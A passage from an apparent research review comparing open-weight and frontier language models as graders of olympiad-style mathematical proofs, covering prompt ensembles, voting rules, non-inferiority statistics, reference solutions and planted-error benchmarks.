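Comparing the judges' objections as well as their verdicts was still worthwhile, because judges often reject a flawed proof for a bad reason. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts mark the errors in 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% of the flawed proofs with an explanation that agreed well enough with the experts' analysis.

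### From finding errors to a usable judge

A judge that rejected a proof whenever any of the 12 prompts produced an objection would reject far too many correct proofs. With the harshest prompt, GPT-OSS-120B rejected 37.3% of them. Even if each prompt led to the rejection of only 10% of correct proofs, independently of the others, at least one of the 12 would object to 72% of them:

$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 0.72$$

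Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search, in which Claude Code adjusted both the prompts and the voting rule to maximise balanced accuracy on the same 200 proofs. After 30 rounds, GPT-OSS-120B matched GPT-5.2 at high effort on those proofs with several combinations of prompts and voting rule. The researchers then used another 400 proofs to choose among the best combinations.

The final ensemble makes 12 calls with 8 prompts. A general grading prompt runs five times, and seven specialised prompts run once each:

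- find the first wrong or unjustified step;
- look hard for a serious flaw, but ignore trivial gaps;
- compare what the problem asks for with what the proof establishes;
- list every claim, and decide whether each doubtful one is fatal or minor;
- check the conditions of every theorem used;
- apply different standards to geometry, algebra and number theory;
- check that number theory and combinatorics proofs cover every case.

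The ensemble accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it. Five rejections are enough to fail a proof, so the five general calls can fail one on their own. The final set excludes the Proof Repair prompt.

Naik and colleagues compared the ensemble with each open-weight model's best single prompt and reported gains of up to 9.1% in balanced accuracy and 15.9% in self-consistency. On ProofBench, the ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0% and its balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, a slightly larger gain in accuracy than the stated maximum. The ensemble also helped on IMO-GradingBench when a grade of 6 counted as correct.

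### Why 12 copies of one prompt did worse

Some of the ensemble's gain could have come from asking 12 times. Naik and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B by running each model's best single prompt 12 times. The repeated prompt had lower accuracy and self-consistency than the ensemble, even though its voting threshold was chosen after seeing the results, which favoured it. Merging 12 prompts into one long prompt and asking once worked about as well as an ordinary prompt. The benefit seems to come from separate calls with different instructions.

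Running a judge repeatedly with the same instructions can't fix a mistake it makes nearly every time. If a judge accepts a particular flawed proof in 95% of its runs, a majority of 12 runs will almost always accept it.

The lower self-consistency is more surprising. Suppose a proof needs eight acceptances out of 12 to pass and gets nine on average. With 12 copies of one prompt, each call accepts the proof with probability 0.75, so it passes 84% of gradings, and three gradings all agree only 60% of the time. Now suppose the 12 prompts differ, and the judge accepts the proof 97% of the time with nine of them and 9% of the time with the other three. The average is still nine, but the proof passes 98% of gradings, and three gradings all agree 94% of the time.

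In general, if call $i$ accepts the proof with probability $p_i$, and the average of these probabilities is $\bar p$, the variance of the number of acceptances is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{12} p_i(1-p_i) = 12\,\bar p(1-\bar p) - \sum_{i=1}^{12}(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when all the prompts are the same. The more the prompts' acceptance probabilities differ, the less the total varies from one grading to the next.

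Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that taking the majority of a judge's repeated verdicts hardly improved its accuracy, but rejecting a proof if any run found an error did improve it. If each run independently has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, a majority of seven runs will find it only 13% of the time, but at least one run will find it 92% of the time. Rejecting a proof after a single reported error works well only if the judge seldom reports errors in correct proofs.

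Their best method also varies the task from call to call. The judge checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error, so it makes at most seven calls. On all of IMO-GradingBench, where only proofs with a score of 7 counted as correct, the method raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs that GPT-5-mini accepted from 92% to 85%. Balanced accuracy rose by about 4 points.

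### Are frontier judges unnecessary?

Naik and colleagues conclude that proof verification doesn't require frontier models. With the ensemble, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly accepted 14% of the flawed proofs in IMO-GradingBench and wrongly rejected 14% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 86%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured a slightly lower 85.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 on the same benchmark in October 2026. But a 2025 open-weight model probably isn't the better judge, and there are reasons to distrust the comparison.

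The ensemble had an advantage on this benchmark because it was developed using at least 200 of the 1,000 proofs, and the rest are for the same 30 problems. One of the prompts instructs the judge to be lenient about calculations in geometry and strict in number theory and combinatorics. This may be good advice in general, or it may reflect how these particular experts graded.

The results on the other two datasets are strong evidence against the objection that the prompts merely exploit quirks of IMO-GradingBench. The prompts raised Qwen3.5-35B's score on ProofBench by almost 10 points, although Claude Code had tuned them for a different model on a different dataset. With the ensemble, Qwen3.5-35B beat both frontier models on ProofBench and roughly matched them on ProofArena.

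But the datasets are not fully independent. IMO-GradingBench and the other two all include problems from USAMO 2025. Naik and colleagues also don't specify where the 400 proofs for the final choice came from. In another experiment, they used a set of 400 that included 100 proofs from each of the other datasets. If they used the same set for the final choice, neither of those datasets was completely new to the ensemble.

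ProofArena is also too small to establish that two judges are equally good. In one of Mahdavi and colleagues' tests, a judge accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 16.65% of the proofs it accepted were correct, so at most 34 of ProofArena's 204 proofs are correct. One more mistake on a correct proof therefore lowers balanced accuracy by at least 1.5 points, and the margin of error for a judge that is right 85% of the time is more than ±6 points. On ProofBench the margin is about ±4 points. A small lead could be due to chance, even though the judges graded the same proofs.

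Using GPT-5 Mini and Claude Code is a less serious problem. GPT-5 Mini described the errors in the first search, but the second search used human grades to measure accuracy, so mistakes in the descriptions could not directly lead the ensemble to wrong verdicts. Claude Code, a frontier coding agent, wrote the prompts, but this only had to be done once, and anyone can now use them with an open-weight model alone. A group that needs new prompts for another kind of mathematics might have to repeat the search.

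A bigger gap in the evidence is that Naik and colleagues did not test the frontier judges with the ensemble. They compared 12 calls to an open-weight model, using prompts tuned for the task, against single calls to frontier models using ordinary prompts. This can be a fair comparison for someone choosing a judge if the 12 calls still cost less. It can't show that the models are equally capable, because the frontier judges might have improved with the ensemble too. Huang and colleagues' method helped almost every model they tested, though weaker models tended to gain more. A frontier judge with the ensemble would therefore probably keep some of its lead.

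Two judges with equal balanced accuracy can also make very different errors. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted 5% of the flawed proofs, while GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble accepted 14%. (The paper describes 14% as "well below" 5%, presumably by mistake.) GPT-5.2 rejected more of the correct proofs, so the two judges could have similar overall scores. But if 90 of 100 proofs are flawed, GPT-5.2 would accept four or five flawed proofs and GPT-OSS-120B about 13.

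Some of GPT-5.2's rejections may have been right. Huang and colleagues had models judge proofs from IMO-GradingBench using their own method, then reviewed rejected proofs that human graders had given full marks. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine were for a critical error that the graders had missed, nine were for a minor one, and two were unfounded. For Gemini 3 Pro, eight of ten were for a critical error. But 18 of 20 rejections by Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model, were unfounded. Huang and colleagues were reviewing their own method, so they had some reason to side with it. If they are right, though, mistaken human labels make the gap between frontier and small open-weight judges look smaller than it is.

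### Size matters more than open weights

The open-weight judges that Naik and colleagues tested were all fairly small. Kong and colleagues included much larger ones in their July 2026 test, which also gave the judges no reference solution. The last column is calculated from the two published shares.

| Judge | Weights | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
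| GPT-5.5 | closed | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 82.5% | 66.9% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | open | 91.5% | 55.2% | 73.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 80.8% | 63.1% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 94.0% | 49.0% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 96.4% | 37.9% | 67.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | open | 95.2% | 38.7% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | closed | 66.9% | 65.0% | 66.0% |

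The best open-weight judges were within 2 points of GPT-5.5 and ahead of the other closed models. GPT-OSS-120B again accepted too many flawed proofs, more than 60% of them, but so did Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5, by contrast, was too strict in 94 of the 95 cases where it rejected a correct proof, often treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as an error.

The scores are lower than in Naik and colleagues' study partly because the mathematics is more advanced. Kong and colleagues also chose proofs on which an open-weight model had given inconsistent verdicts, so the set contains few easy cases.

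Kong and colleagues then trained that open-weight model, which has 35 billion parameters, on expert annotations. Their final judge runs the model eight times and accepts a proof only if every verdict is positive. On 94 proofs held out of the training data, it accepted 79.4% of the correct proofs and rejected 85.0% of the flawed ones, compared with 63.2% and 80.0% for GPT-5.5, which was run once per proof. The extra runs explain only a small part of the lead, because the trained model already had a balanced accuracy of 79.2% without the eight-vote rule, compared with 71.6% for GPT-5.5. But the test was small, and the training data may have included other proofs of the same problems.

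Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, argue that reliable judging of open-ended proofs needs the strongest models, which they considered too expensive to use at scale. So they chose problems with known final answers and had GPT-OSS-120B check the answer first, then whether the argument was complete. On 200 solutions, this procedure was 93.5% accurate when they compared it with GPT-5.4's verdicts and resolved the disagreements by hand. This comparison would have missed any mistake that both models made. The known answers also made the task easier by ruling out many flawed solutions before GPT-OSS-120B had to judge the reasoning. Grayzel, whose judges had a full reference solution, doesn't claim that his results apply to judging without one.

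## Judging proofs with a reference solution

In a comparison published in August 2026, Grayzel gave every judge the same proofs and prompt, along with a reference solution for each problem. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human pass/fail decisions about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did, and it cost a hundredth as much at May 2026 prices.

### The task and the three samples

Each judge reads the problem, the reference solution and the candidate solution, then answers with 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. IMO-GradingBench also has a marking scheme for every problem, but Grayzel did not give it to the judges. His prompt, lightly adapted from the one Luong and colleagues published, contains only general descriptions of the four ratings. A group can therefore use this setup for any problem with a known solution, without writing a marking scheme. It also avoids a source of error that Dekoninck and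 colleagues found when they graded USAMO 2026, where small flaws in the wording of the marking schemes often misled their judges.

A grade of 6 or 7 counts as a pass. The human grades keep their full range, so a judge that gives 6 points to a proof with a human grade of 4 has wrongly accepted it.

Grayzel tested three open-weight judges (GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Google's Gemma-4-31B) and two frontier judges (Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). He used a random exploratory sample of 200 proofs to choose the open-weight judges, their settings and a majority rule for combining them. He then compared these judges with the frontier ones on a separate validation sample of 200. He set aside the remaining 600 proofs until the end to check ideas that came up during the analysis. Choosing and measuring the judges on the same proofs would have made the chosen ones look better than they are,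 because some would have been chosen for lucky results on those proofs. The validation proofs answer the same 30 problems as the rest of the benchmark, so they test the judges on new proofs but include few, if any, new problems.

On the exploratory sample, Gemma's grades were 0.55 points too high on average and DeepSeek's were 0.79 points too low. GPT-OSS was within 0.2 points of the human average. Grayzel chose these three partly because he expected their opposite biases to cancel out in a vote.

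### Agreement and price on 200 proofs

The human graders passed 57 of the 200 validation proofs. The balanced accuracies below are calculated from other figures in Grayzel's paper, which does not report the accuracies itself.

| Judge | Weights | Agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy | Cost of 200 gradings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | open | 87.5% | 0.716 | 88.6% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | open | 86.0% | 0.664 | 83.9% | $0.70 |
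| Majority of the three open-weight judges | open | 85.5% | 0.673 | 86.7% | $1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 85.5% | 0.680 | 87.7% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default effort | closed | 84.0% | 0.655 | 87.2% | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | open | 79.5% | 0.568 | 83.0% | $0.71 |

Each grading cost about a sixth of a cent with GPT-OSS, 3.5 cents with Gemini and 16 cents with Opus. At high reasoning effort, Gemini cost four times as much and agreed with the humans no more often. Agreement rates have a margin of error of about ±5 points, so the order of the top five rows in the table is uncertain.

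DeepSeek and Opus had similar overall agreement with the human graders but made different kinds of errors. DeepSeek accepted 45 of the 57 proofs that the humans had passed, while Opus accepted 53. DeepSeek made up for this by rejecting more of the flawed proofs, which were much more common. The choice between them therefore matters to someone who wants to avoid discarding good proofs. GPT-OSS was close to Opus on both kinds of error.

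GPT-OSS came out three months before IMO-GradingBench, so it can't have trained on these graded proofs. The other four judges came out after the benchmark, so only they could have benefited from training on it.

### What "no worse" means

Grayzel's main conclusion is that GPT-OSS, DeepSeek and the majority vote are statistically no worse than either frontier judge. An ordinary significance test could not support this, since a study may fail to find a difference simply because it is too small (Axelsson, 2025, *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*). With only 20 proofs, even a poor judge might not differ significantly from Opus.

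A non-inferiority test, which comes from medical trials, starts from the assumption that a new method is unacceptably worse than the standard one. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest shortfall that would be acceptable. The new method passes only if the confidence interval for its difference from the standard rules out a larger shortfall. A small sample gives a wide interval, which makes the test harder to pass.

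Grayzel set the margin at 5 percentage points, or 10 of the 200 proofs, and used 90% confidence intervals, which *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* gives as the recommended form. Only the lower end of the interval matters, and a 90% interval leaves a 5% risk of error at that end.

| Judge | Difference from Opus, in points | 90% interval | No worse at a 5-point margin? |
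|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +2.0 | −2.0 to +6.0 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.5 | −3.5 to +4.5 | yes |
| Majority of three | 0.0 | −3.0 to +3.5 | yes |
| Gemma-4-31B | −6.0 | −9.5 to −3.0 | no |

The first three also passed against Gemini. To show that GPT-OSS was *better* than Opus, Grayzel would have needed an interval entirely above zero, and this one extends down to −2.0. *Through the looking glass* also describes an equivalence test, which requires the whole interval to lie within the margin on both sides. DeepSeek and the majority vote passed this test against Opus. GPT-OSS failed only because it might be more than 5 points better than Opus.

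Grayzel repeated the tests, drawing whole problems at random instead of single proofs. He also replaced each open-weight judge's first-run score with its average over four runs, because GPT-OSS's first-run score of 87.5% was the highest of its four. All three still passed. The difference between GPT-OSS and Opus became −0.5 points, with an interval from −4.3 to +3.4.

That last interval is only just within the margin, so it matters whether 5 points is a reasonable choice. Axelsson advises asking how large an advantage for the standard would be acceptable given the benefits of the alternative. A group that saves 99% of the cost might well accept 5 points. Axelsson also describes a stricter rule, common in drug trials, that limits the margin to half the smallest plausible advantage of the standard over a placebo. The equivalent of a placebo here is a judge that fails every proof. Opus agreed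 with the humans 14 points more often than such a judge would, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 22 points, so the margin would be half of 6, or about 3 points. At that margin, GPT-OSS would have passed against Opus on its first run but failed on its four-run average, and DeepSeek would have done the opposite.

Axelsson warns that a badly run trial can make two treatments look alike. Wrong human labels have this effect on judges. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, a judge with true accuracy $a$ agrees with the labels at a rate of

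$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e),$$

so any true difference between two judges shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$. With 5% of labels wrong, about the rate that the double-graded proofs in the Open Proof Corpus imply, a true gap of 5.5 points would look like 5. This is too small an effect to overturn Grayzel's result.

Non-inferiority to one judge also doesn't imply non-inferiority to another. A new judge almost 5 points worse than GPT-OSS could pass a test against it and still be more than 5 points worse than Opus. Similarly, a judge that is non-inferior to Opus 4.7 may be inferior to its successors.

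### Combining three judges

Grayzel then ran the three open-weight judges on all 1,000 proofs, 341 of which the humans had passed. Under the majority rule a proof passes if at least two judges accept it, and under the unanimity rule all three must.

In this larger test, the best single judge was DeepSeek, not GPT-OSS. The balanced accuracies again follow from the published figures.

| Judge or rule | Agreement | Kappa | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
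|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 0.717 | 81.5% | 81.2% | 85.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 0.668 | 71.6% | 88.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 0.604 | 64.0% | 95.3% | 83.8% |
| Majority | 86.3% | 0.711 | 74.4% | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| Unanimity | 87.9% | 0.725 | 85.5% | 77.7% | 85.4% |

The majority rule passed 418 proofs, 107 of them wrongly, and the unanimity rule passed 310, 45 of them wrongly. Unanimity thus passes 62 fewer flawed proofs but also 46 fewer correct ones. Agreement is 1.6 points higher under unanimity, which is within the margin of error, while balanced accuracy is 2.1 points higher under the majority rule. Which rule is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how common correct proofs are. If only 10 in 100 proofs were correct and the error rates stayed the same, 56% of the proofs that passed unanimously would be correct, compared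 with 38% under the majority rule.

Gemma's vote has almost no effect on the unanimity rule's verdicts. Gemma rejected only about four of the 340 proofs that DeepSeek accepted. Across the whole benchmark, requiring its approval in addition to DeepSeek's and GPT-OSS's changes the verdict on only one proof. Leaving Gemma out would save about two fifths of the cost.

This overlap also explains why the opposite biases did not cancel out in the majority vote. When DeepSeek accepts a proof, Gemma nearly always accepts it too, so the proof passes. But when DeepSeek rejects one, the other two judges often outvote it, so the majority vote is lenient.

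Grayzel noticed the advantage of unanimity only while analysing the data, so before grading the 600 held-out proofs he recorded a prediction that unanimity would win. On those proofs, unanimity tied with the majority rule at 87.3% agreement, and DeepSeek alone reached 87.8%. As in the earlier data, unanimity had higher precision than the majority rule (86.1% against 77.6%) but lower recall (78.3% against 92.3%).

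Dekoninck and colleagues used a similar rule on USAMO 2026 with three frontier judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. If the three grades were within one point of each other, the lowest one counted, because the researchers had found model judges too generous. With a pass mark, this is the same as requiring all three judges to pass the proof. When the grades were further apart, each judge saw all three evaluations and tried to resolve the disagreement.

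Combining judges helps more when they make different mistakes. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) tests judges on 90 human-graded proofs, using marking schemes derived from reference solutions. A single grading by a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model was far from the human grade on about eight of the 90 proofs, too many for the researchers to use it. Repeated gradings helped, but the correlation with human grades rose above 0.8 only when the researchers added Gemini judges. Grayzel's three judges clearly differ in severity, but the small gains from combining them suggest that they often notice the same errors.

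### The order reverses on ProofBench

Grayzel also ran the open-weight judges once on the 435 proofs that Ma and colleagues collected for ProofBench, again with reference solutions and no marking schemes. This time the three judges ranked in the opposite order.

| Judge or rule | Kappa, IMO-GradingBench | Kappa, ProofBench | Balanced accuracy, IMO-GradingBench | Balanced accuracy, ProofBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
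| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.717 | 0.609 | 85.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.668 | 0.684 | 85.3% | 87.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.604 | 0.730 | 83.8% | 88.4% |
| Majority | 0.711 | 0.746 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Unanimity | 0.725 | 0.644 | 85.4% | 78.2% |

ProofBench has a lower share of passes, which affects kappa, but balanced accuracy shows the same reversal. DeepSeek fell the most, accepting 81% of the good proofs in IMO-GradingBench but only 61% of those in ProofBench. A group that had chosen DeepSeek for its result on 1,000 proofs would have discarded 37 of the 94 good proofs in ProofBench. Requiring unanimity has the same problem, since one strict judge is enough to fail a proof. Its precision was again the highest, at 88.7%, but its recall fell to 58.5%.

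The majority vote was the safest choice across the two benchmarks. It had the highest balanced accuracy in the table on one and came within a point of the highest on the other. This consistency is a better argument for a jury than its performance on either benchmark alone, because a group seldom knows in advance which judge will work best on its proofs.

Self-preference may partly explain the improvement of Gemma, a Google model. Google's models wrote all the solutions in IMO-GradingBench but only a third of those in ProofBench, and Gemma wrongly accepted 28% of the flawed proofs in the first set and 8% in the second. But the other two judges also made fewer such errors on ProofBench, so ProofBench's flawed proofs were probably easier to recognise. The two explanations can't be separated using these figures.

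Grayzel checked whether DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured proofs by a related model, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed fewer proofs than the experts did for each of the three models that wrote them, by 2.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 4.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.9 for o3. With 145 proofs per model, these gaps are about four, seven and ten proofs, too few to establish a preference.

Grayzel's budget did not allow running the frontier judges on ProofBench or the other 800 proofs in IMO-GradingBench. They ran only once on the validation sample, so it's unclear how much their results would vary between runs. The evidence that open-weight judges are no worse than frontier ones therefore comes from 200 proofs of 30 problems. DeepSeek's recall changed so much between benchmarks that it would be risky to assume the same result would hold on ProofBench.

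### Proofs near the pass mark

Of the 45 proofs that the three judges unanimously but wrongly accepted, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. The judges could not give those grades, so a judge that considered a proof mostly right but incomplete had to choose between 1 and 6, and a 6 is a pass. Only 13 of the 310 accepted proofs, or 4%, had a human grade of 3 or less. The judges' agreement is therefore more useful for filtering out bad proofs than for finding complete ones, since a proof with a grade of 4 has a real gap.

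The scale also affects the comparison between judges. Luong and colleagues put human grades from 4 to 6 in the "almost" category, worth 6 points. Their four categories are roughly equal in size, so about 500 of the 1,000 proofs are "correct" or "almost". Since only 341 have a grade of 6 or 7, about 160 must have a 4 or 5. A judge that put every proof in the right category would give each of these 160 proofs 6 points, and Grayzel would count them as wrongly accepted. The judge's agreement would be only about 84%, close to what Opus and Gemini scored on the validation sample.

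A judge can exceed 84% by rounding such proofs down to 1, as a strict judge like DeepSeek will tend to do. Some of the differences in agreement may therefore come from how judges round rather than how well they find errors. Grayzel breaks down the wrongly accepted proofs by human grade only for the unanimity rule, so it is unclear how much rounding affects the frontier judges.

Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 of the 121 proofs on which the judges' unanimity rule and the human graders disagreed, to find out which side was right. GPT-5.5 used the same prompt and saw neither side's grade.

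| Disputed proofs | Regraded | GPT-5.5 sided with the judges | GPT-5.5 sided with the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges passed, humans failed | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Judges failed, humans passed | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 18 | 22 |

With 40 proofs, a 22 to 18 split is statistically indistinguishable from an even one. GPT-5.5's explanations often depended on a convention, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Even when GPT-5.5 and the humans both failed a proof, they disagreed on how much of it was right. GPT-5.5 gave these proofs 0 or 1 points and differed from the human grade by 2.9 points on average.

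The regrading suggests that many of the disputes are not plain mistakes by the judges. But it can't reveal errors that judges and humans share, because Grayzel regraded only disputed proofs. GPT-5.5 may also miss some of the same errors as GPT-OSS, another OpenAI model.

On the validation sample, the frontier judges' ranking of proofs agreed better with the human grades, with a rank correlation of 0.71 compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the open-weight judges. Grayzel therefore considers a frontier judge the safer choice for ranking proofs. But on all 1,000 proofs, the individual open-weight judges reached 0.70 to 0.74, and the median of their three grades reached 0.765. The frontier judges' lead may be due to chance in the smaller sample, and only running them on the full benchmark could show whether it is.

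### Does the reference solution close the gap?

Naik and colleagues found that open-weight judges were up to about 10% less accurate than frontier judges when neither had a reference solution. Grayzel suggests that the gap disappears in his study because the reference makes judging easier. Without a reference, a judge may have to solve much of the problem to tell whether a step is valid. Comparing the candidate proof with an argument that is known to work should require less mathematical ability.

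This is plausible, but the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm it, although they share a benchmark and two judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The choice of measure doesn't explain the different results for GPT-OSS, because GPT-OSS also matches the frontier judges on balanced accuracy in Grayzel's study. DeepSeek and Gemma, however, still trail the frontier judges by about 4 points on that measure, which is not far below the average gap of 6 or 7 points in Naik and colleagues' study.

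The pass mark may matter more. Naik and colleagues found that open-weight judges mainly erred by accepting flawed proofs, and they counted a proof graded 6 as flawed. Grayzel counts such a proof as a pass, so overlooking a minor error doesn't make a judge's verdict wrong.

Reasoning effort is another possible cause. Grayzel ran GPT-OSS at its highest effort setting, which raised its agreement by 12 points over the lowest setting on the exploratory sample. Naik and colleagues did not use high effort for the open-weight judges in their main comparison. When they tried it on 400 proofs, still without references, the judges became more accurate.

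In the closest thing to a controlled test, Ma and colleagues had the same judges grade the same proofs with and without a reference solution. If Grayzel is right, the reference should bring weaker judges closer to stronger ones. It did for GPT-4o, whose mean error was 1.32 points larger than o3's without the reference and 1.04 points larger with it. But for DeepSeek-R1, the gap in mean error grew from 1.16 to 1.41 points. The judges were 2025 models, and they graded on a points scale rather than pass or fail.

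Results from Ospanov and colleagues suggest why a reference might not help every weak judge. On average, a reference solution and a marking scheme together raised the judges' QWK by 0.06, but GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did better without either. They found that these two models often could not follow the reference and made things up. Comparing a proof with a reference also takes some ability, especially if the proof uses a different method.

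Research outside mathematics gives better support for the idea that a reference makes the choice of judge less important. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 older open-weight models choose the better of two responses to an instruction. Their accuracy averaged 72.3% with a basic prompt and no reference, 74.0% with a reference by GPT-4o, and 79.1% when the prompt also gave detailed instructions on how to use the reference. The judges also agreed with one another more often, 81.4% of the time instead of 76.6%. However, picking the better response is a very different task from checking a proof.

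A direct test would be to run Grayzel's five judges with and without the reference, keeping the proofs, prompt, pass mark and reasoning effort the same, and measure how much the gap between open-weight and frontier judges changes. The extra run on the validation sample would cost about $41 at his prices, but the sample's 200 proofs are probably too few. The interval for a single gap was about 4 points either way, and for a change in the gap it could be nearly 6, about as large as the effect in question. Judging all 1,000 proofs with and without the reference would cost about $410 and narrow the interval for the change to between 2 and 3 points either way.

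## Partial credit, planted errors and student work

In Grayzel's study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the same pass/fail decision as the human graders on about 87% of proofs. Giving each proof the right number of points is harder, especially when someone has deliberately hidden errors in it. In October 2026, Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models on 48 such solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems.

They started from a correct solution to each problem, drew a target grade at random, and planted errors that should lower the solution to that grade under the marking scheme. The 48 solutions contain 71 planted errors. Logical gaps (27) and misapplied theorems (18) are the most common, and only eight are calculation errors. An error in a fundamental step lowers the grade more, because later steps that rely on it also lose points.

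### Scores on planted errors

The two experts' initial grades had a QWK of 0.76, and the experts then agreed on one grade for each solution. No model reached the 0.70 yardstick for automated scoring, even with the reference solution and marking scheme. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came closest, at 0.69, when the researchers averaged 16 of its grades. Without either aid, GPT-5-mini did best, at 0.53, also with 16 grades averaged.

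The table shows four of the judges. The first QWK column and the bias come from a single call with both aids and the same prompt for every judge. The last two columns are averages over repeated single calls.

| Judge | Weights | QWK, one call | Bias, in points | Average QWK, both aids | Average QWK, no aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | open | 0.59 | −0.69 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 0.45 | +1.35 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
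| Qwen3.5-27B | open | 0.33 | +1.73 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 0.20 | +2.24 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Open-weight judges ranked both first and last here, so whether a judge is open-weight is a poor guide to its quality. DeepSeek models had the three highest averages with both aids, from 0.59 to 0.63, ahead of GPT-5 (0.56) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.51). These closed models were not among the strongest of October 2026, though. Settings also matter, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average fell from 0.63 to 0.23 with reasoning turned off.

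All these figures are very uncertain. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's grades had a Pearson correlation of 0.66 with the human grades. If the 48 solutions were independent, the 95% interval for that correlation would be 0.46 to 0.80, and Gemini 3 Pro's would be 0.30 to 0.71. The solutions cover only six problems, so the true intervals are probably wider. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's lead over Gemini 3 Pro could therefore be luck, but its lead over Kimi K2.5 is more convincing. Some of the uncertainty comes from variation between runs of the same judge. Kimi K2.5's correlation of 0.20 came from a below-average run, and the average across its runs was 0.28.

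### When a marking scheme makes a judge worse

The marking scheme made every judge more accurate on ProofBench, but here Qwen3.5-27B, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-8B did clearly worse with the aids than without them. Qwen3-8B fell from 0.18 to 0.08. GPT-5-mini fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.42.

Ospanov and colleagues compared what the same judge wrote with and without aids. One solution to Problem 6 received a human grade of 0 because it set up the wrong graph at the start. Without aids, Kimi K2.5 listed six major problems and gave the solution 0.7 points on average. With aids, it gave the solution 7 points in all 16 attempts and called the same graph "a viable reformulation".

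The marking scheme for this problem gives points for defining a graph, for applying Hall's theorem (which determines when everyone in one group can get a partner from another) and for reducing the problem to a smaller case. The flawed solution attempts all three. GPT-5-mini pointed out that the graph was wrong but still gave partial credit for the steps that depended on it, and the average score it gave rose from 0.75 points without aids to 5.6 with them. Because a marking scheme splits grading into separate decisions, a weak judge can look for each named step without checking whether an earlier mistake invalidates it.

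Planted errors probably make this worse, because a solution made by damaging the reference keeps the reference's outline and much of its wording. With reasoning turned off and both aids provided, Qwen3.5-27B had a QWK of 0.80 on the model-written proofs of ProofBench and only 0.36 on the USAMO 2025 solutions. Some of that difference may come from ProofBench having more proofs that are obvious failures.

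The direction of the errors also differed from ProofBench, where judges without aids were too generous. On the planted errors, most judges were too generous with the aids and too harsh without them. GPT-5's bias was +0.96 points with the aids and −0.60 without them. A likely reason is that most of a damaged solution is still right. A judge following the marking scheme takes off only the points that the error affects, whereas a judge without one may find the error and fail the whole proof.

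### Arguing for every grade

Asking the same judge again does little about a consistent bias. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 gradings agreed with each other on 38 of the 48 solutions, so a majority vote usually repeated the first answer. Ospanov and colleagues designed MABGrader to get more varied opinions out of one model. The name refers to the multi-armed bandit, the problem of dividing a limited number of plays among slot machines whose payouts are unknown. It works as follows:

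1. The model writes eight arguments in separate calls, one for each grade from 0 to 7. Each makes the best case for its grade.
2. In further calls, the same model rates how fair each argument is, from 1 to 5. MABGrader converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.
3. After one rating for every argument, MABGrader spends eight more ratings where they seem most useful.
4. The grade with the best-rated argument wins, and the lower grade wins a tie.

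To choose which argument to rate next, MABGrader calculates a score for each:

$$\text{average rating} + 0.25\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N}}$$

Here $t$ is the current round and $N$ is the number of ratings the argument already has. The second term favours arguments with few ratings. Suppose the argument for 5 points always gets the top rating (1.0), the one for 6 points gets 0.75, and the rest get 0.5 or less. The leader gets the ratings in rounds 9 to 11. By round 12 its score has fallen to 1.28, while the runner-up, with only one rating, has 1.31 and is rated again. None of the others gets a second rating within the 16 rounds. If two arguments have close ratings, they share the extra rounds.

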